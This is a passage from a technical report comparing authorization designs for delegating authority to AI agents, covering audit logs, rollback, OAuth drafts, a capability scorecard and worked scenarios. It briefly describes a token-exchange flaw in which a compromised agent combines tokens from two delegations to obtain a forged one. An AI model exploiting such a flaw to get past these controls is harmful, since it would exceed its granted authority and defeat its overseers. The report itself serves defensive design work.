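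**Edit logs** help people find a bad change and the actions that followed it. In Muruaga's design, each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Somebody could still delete the newest entries undetected, unless the company regularly publishes the latest hash or stores the log where nobody can delete from it. Bucci recommends keeping the enforcement point separate from the decision point. Otherwise, investigators may not be able to tell an action that the system approved from one that bypassed the decision.

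A mandatory log can stop work when it fails. Muruaga's gateway refuses every action when it cannot reach the log, so work stops if either the log or the record is down. Bucci accepts that emergency and safety-critical systems may need to continue without a check, but only if their designers have justified the exception in advance.

**Versioned rollback** lets an administrator restore an earlier state of the record. A draft format for policy stores in the AuthZEN family saves every version as a separate package that nobody can change or delete, according to Zagidulin and Caballero. But restoring an old version also cancels any good edits made since:

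| Time | What happens | May the planner edit the folder? |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The system saves version 7 | Yes |
| 10:00 | An administrator gives all agents edit access by mistake | Yes |
| 10:05 | Alice changes the planner to "read" and excludes it from the general rule | No |
| 10:20 | The administrator restores version 7 | Yes |

The rollback removes the mistake but also restores the permission Alice withdrew from the planner. The administrator should reverse only the 10:00 edit, or reapply every later withdrawal before putting the old version into use.

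Neither method undoes what agents did between 10:00 and 10:20, and some actions approved in that time may still be queued. Shajari's design gives an agent's authority a version number that increases whenever the authority changes. If the system approves a share order under version 41 and the agent's authority changes before the order goes out, the enforcement point refuses the order because the current version is 42. The agent can then ask again under the corrected rules. Shajari tested this with a simulated stockbroker. The design works only where the enforcement point can stop an action just before it takes effect.

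## Which designs are ready, and which suits which case?

Google has relied on Zanzibar for years, while the published evidence for SUDP is a set of proofs and a timing test of 100 calls. A company choosing a design would want to know whether others use it in production, whether its specification is stable, whether separate teams have built it, and whether anyone has tried it with agents. A design can do well on some of these and badly on others.

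### Drafts and standards

Many of the newest designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone can submit an individual draft, which is only a proposal and expires after six months unless its author posts a new version. If a working group adopts the draft, the group takes over the text and can still change any of it. The group later sends a finished version to the IETF's steering group, which decides whether to publish it.

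Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth working group alone. Two individual drafts from 2026 give an idea of the range:

- Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, describes a server that keeps a user's credentials in a vault and uses them for agents, as a custodian does.
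- Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, describes a chain of permissions that travels with each request, so a service can check every step without contacting the earlier parties. The title page names the OAuth working group, but the group has not adopted the draft.

| Document | Standing | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Published standard | 2012, with new security guidance in January 2025 |
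| OAuth 2.1 | Working group draft | Version 16, September 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues' agent guidance | Adopted; the working group's own version has replaced it | September 2026 |
| AAuth | Individual draft | Version 11, September 2026; lapses 29 March 2027 |
| Sweeney's vault protocol | Individual draft | Version 00, July 2026; lapses 29 January 2027 |
| Hassan's delegation chain | Individual draft | Version 01, September 2026; lapses 6 March 2027 |

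The OAuth working group planned to send OAuth 2.1 to the steering group in December 2026, but Zagidulin and Caballero note that an OAuth 2.0 system that follows the 2025 security guidance is already very close to 2.1. OAuth 2.1 still allows bearer tokens and shared client secrets, so adopting it will not by itself take credentials away from agents.

The guidance by Kasselman and colleagues explains how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. It has wide industry backing, with authors from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's page marks the original draft as expired only because the working group's version replaced it.

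Standards for chains of agents are less advanced. The charter of the IETF's OAuth group, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), was approved in June and includes work on agents that act across several organisations. According to Sweeney, the IETF has approved one document on carrying identity from one organisation to another, but the document does not limit what each step may do.

Sweeney also describes a flaw in token exchange reported to the OAuth group in February 2026. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain can submit a subject token from one delegation and an actor token from another. The server may then sign a token describing a delegation that never happened.

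### Readiness for agents

The next table separates use in ordinary software from evidence with agents.

| Design | Use in ordinary software | Specification | Separate implementations | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth tokens | Standard practice at most large services | Stable | Many | Wide use, including large thefts of tokens |
| Relationship record | Google's Zanzibar, at very large scale | No common format for the record | Zanzibar, OpenFGA and SpiceDB | Speed tests on synthetic data |
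| Policy engine | Cedar, a mature rule language | AuthZEN queries final; agent extensions still drafts | Several engines can answer AuthZEN queries | One published agent and small demonstrations |
| Live references | Cloudflare's Workers platform | OCapN still a draft | Several, with different protocols | A beta product with heavy use, but no published attack tests |
| Capability certificates | Some deployments | Written formats, but no shared vocabulary for restrictions | Several formats | AgentCap, tested mainly on single agents |
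| Credential proxy | Long-standing practice in secret management | No common standard | Several products | Products built for agents |
| Custodian with user approval | Research prototypes | Research papers | SUDP and MiniScope use different protocols | Timing tests and simulated users |
| Person's or organisation's own server | Exploratory software | AAuth, an individual draft | Four for AAuth | No measurements |

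Zanzibar's performance at Google is good evidence that checks against a shared record can be fast and reliable, but weaker evidence that such a record would work when agents keep appointing other agents. Zagidulin and Caballero report that OpenAI publicly uses and promotes SpiceDB, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar. But an AI company can use such a system to protect its data without using it for delegation between agents.

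Credential proxies have no common standard, but companies can already get several that work with agents. The products' documentation describes how they keep keys out of an agent's reach, but includes much less about how often a hijacked agent can misuse the proxies.

The four implementations of AAuth that Hardt lists are also not fully independent, since one is from Hardt's own company and two are from a single developer. They cover different parts of the protocol, so they do not show that separate teams could build all of it and have their versions work together.

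VERA and Bounded Agents are research designs for additions to a permission system. Zhou and Zhang point out that such systems depend on participants keeping shared information consistent and on well-chosen rules for withdrawal.

### The Decentralized Identity Foundation's scorecard

The broadest comparison of specifications is the one by Zagidulin and Caballero. Their working group agreed on the text on 17 November 2026, and DIF's steering committee has yet to approve it. They judge each specification on seven required criteria and one optional one:

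1. **Attenuation:** A party can pass on part of its permission.
2. **Accountability:** The system distinguishes an agent from the person or organisation responsible for it.
3. **Confused deputy resistance:** A request ties the permission to the resource it names.
4. **Policy:** A permission can include or refer to rules, such as "only during working hours".
5. **Chaining:** An agent can delegate to another agent.
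6. **Use across organisations:** A service can check a permission without giving the other organisation's agents accounts.
7. **Self-revocation:** The holder, or somebody else in the chain, can withdraw a delegation.
8. **Proof of possession (optional):** The requester proves that it controls a key.

The scorecard also covers delegated SD-JWT, an individual draft that lets the holder of a signed credential pass limited authority to someone else.

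| Criterion | OAuth | AAuth | zCaps and UCAN | KYA-OS | Cedar | AuthZEN | Delegated SD-JWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Through the server only | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial | No | No |
| Accountability | Yes, if clients use their own keys | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Confused deputy resistance | Partial | Yes, in three of four modes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partial |
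| Policy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes | Partial | No |
| Chaining | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Use across organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial | No | Yes |
| Self-revocation | Partial | Partial | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial, in a draft extension | No |
| Proof of possession | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

No specification fully meets all seven required criteria. zCaps and UCAN do best on the mechanics of delegation, but neither identifies the person or company responsible for an agent, and neither has standard terms for restrictions. Cedar handles both well but has no permission that an agent could carry to another organisation.

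Zagidulin and Caballero therefore recommend combining designs. An identity system would establish who is responsible, a certificate chain would carry the permission, and a language such as Cedar would express its restrictions. A component outside the agent would sign each request. No common standard yet lets any two of the specifications they reviewed work together in this way.

The AAuth column describes version 10 and may need revising. Its verdicts on accountability and chaining rely partly on a record of earlier agents, which version 11 removed from the tokens that services read. Version 11 also strengthened revocation. Hardt now recommends that when a Person Server revokes a person token, it also revoke the tokens it issued further along the chain.

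Relationship records are missing from the main scorecard, but an appendix rates one such system, SpiceDB. It gets "yes" for policy, "no" for confused deputy resistance, use across organisations and self-revocation, and "partial" for everything else. One problem is that a later party in a chain may be able to remove a restriction that an earlier party added. Ibrahim and Li's overlay would probably do better on chaining, because it records each delegation and traces it back to a person.

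### What an identity-based designer would weigh differently

Zagidulin and Caballero openly favour capability systems. They consider certificates the only workable basis for passing authority along a chain, and advise against relying on AuthZEN alone for access decisions. Their criteria reflect this preference, most clearly on self-revocation, where they give full credit when a holder or delegator can withdraw a permission, but only partial credit when an administrator does so through a central store.

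A designer of identity-based systems could reasonably reverse that order. Suppose the security team at Alice's company finds that the planner has been hijacked, and nobody knows who delegated what to it. With Cedar, the team can add one "forbid" rule that overrides every permission the planner has. With certificates, the team has to find every certificate the planner can use, or get each service to block the planner's keys. That is harder if the planner uses a new key for each delegation, as Zagidulin and Caballero suggest for privacy.

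The scorecard has no row for whether one edit changes every later decision, or for whether an owner can list everyone with access. Shared records and policy engines would score better with those rows added, but they would still be vulnerable to confused deputies.

### Which servers have to be reachable

Zagidulin and Caballero also compare which servers each specification needs at five stages. In the table, "None" means that no server is needed at that stage, provided the service has already saved any keys or rules it needs.

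| Specification | Obtain authority | Pass it on | Use it | Verify it | Learn of a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Authorisation server | Authorisation server | The service | None for self-contained tokens; authorisation server for opaque ones | Authorisation server, or wait for expiry |
| AAuth | Agent provider, and in most modes the service or Person Server | Person Server | The service | None | The server that holds the authority |
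| zCaps and UCAN | None | None | The service | None, if the service has the whole chain | The service's own revocation records |
| KYA-OS | Usually a server with a consent page | None | The tool server | Registry that holds the chain | Each issuer's status list |
| Cedar | Policy store | Policy store | Local policy engine | None | Policy store |
| AuthZEN | Not defined | Not defined | Decision point | Decision point | Decision point's policy store |
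| Delegated SD-JWT | Credential issuer | None | The service | None | Issuer's status list, for the original credential only |

Only zCaps and UCAN need no server at either of the first two stages, but even with these, the service needs a connection to receive notice of a withdrawal.

### Choosing for agents inside one company

If Alice's company runs the planner, the reader and the folder service itself, a relationship record such as OpenFGA is a good fit, with permissions attached to tasks and an enforcement point in front of each service. The platform can identify the agents, as SPIRE does, so they don't need shared API keys.

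With the figures from the earlier example, the withdrawal delay is at most 5 seconds for edits if the folder service looks up every one, and at most 15 seconds for reads if it caches the lookup results. The delay can last minutes if the files are in a cloud service with its own permission system.

The company mainly has to trust whoever can write to the record. It also relies on the enforcement points, not the agents, to determine which task each request belongs to.

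Cedar would be better if access depended mainly on general conditions. If the company could not tolerate agents stopping whenever the record was down, it could issue 15-minute tokens instead. About two-thirds of the agents would then keep working through a five-minute outage, but withdrawing authority could take 15 minutes to affect them all.

### Choosing for organisations with a poor connection

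Now suppose Alice's company has a building site whose internet connection works for a few minutes every 12 hours. A server on the site stores the project folder. The planner, which also runs there, needs to let an inspection firm's agent read the plans.

zCaps fit this case well. Alice signs a certificate for the planner, and the planner signs a narrower one for the firm's agent. The site's server can check both while offline, provided it has the necessary keys. A separate component should hold each agent's signing key. KYA-OS would work less well because it depends on a registry and status lists that the server could seldom reach. UCAN could also work, but it leaves the handling of undelivered revocations undefined.

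The withdrawal delay depends on how long the certificates last. Suppose Alice issues new ones each time the connection works:

| Certificate lifetime | Longest withdrawal delay | Time agents can work in each 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 week | 12 hours, or up to a week if the connection fails | 12 hours |

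If the agents have to work day and night, Alice must accept a delay of about 12 hours before withdrawing their authority takes effect. Sending three consecutive four-hour certificates together would not shorten the delay, because the site would already have all three when she changed her mind. She could allow reading for 12 hours but require a live connection for deletions.

The main trusted party is the site's server, which checks the certificates and applies revocations. Alice also has to remember that a holder who passes on a narrow permission can keep using the broader credential, a problem Hassan acknowledges. If the planner only needs to read the plans and appoint a reader, its certificate should not allow editing.

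Hassan's draft suits similar cases but is less flexible about narrowing the permissions an agent passes on. It compares permissions as exact text, so an agent with "read:project" cannot pass on "read:project/budget" unless its own permission also lists it.

With a reliable connection, the companies could instead use short-lived tokens from a server, or AAuth once it matures, and Alice could withdraw access much sooner. If the inspection firm had to prove which company was legally responsible for its agent, KYA-OS would have an advantage over zCaps.

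### Choosing for a personal assistant that needs API keys

Suppose Alice wants an assistant to use a messaging service and a weather service that accept only API keys. The most practical choice is a credential proxy on her computer that runs outside the assistant's sandbox and accepts no connections from other machines. The proxy can add the weather key to any forecast request, and it can show Alice the recipient and text of each message for her approval.

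Companies can use credential proxies now. SUDP links approval to action more strongly, but it is still a research design. MiniScope's method of choosing permissions relies on OAuth scopes, so it is a poor fit for plain API keys, which may have none.

If the proxy reads its rules at every request, removing the messaging service from the list blocks the next message, so the withdrawal delay is only the time a message already on its way takes to finish. If someone has stolen the key itself, Alice has to cancel it at the service, and the cancellation may not work as quickly, as Aikido found with Google's keys.

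The main trusted party is the proxy, which holds all her keys, so Alice should use the narrowest ones that each service offers.

If the assistant has to work while her computer is off, she could use a hosted vault like the one Sweeney proposes, but she would have to trust its operator with her credentials. If the services began to accept signed requests, she could use AAuth's simplest mode, which Hardt presents as a direct replacement for API keys. Each service would recognise the agent by its signature, so the agent would no longer need a shared secret, but each service would again keep its own list of what the agent may do.
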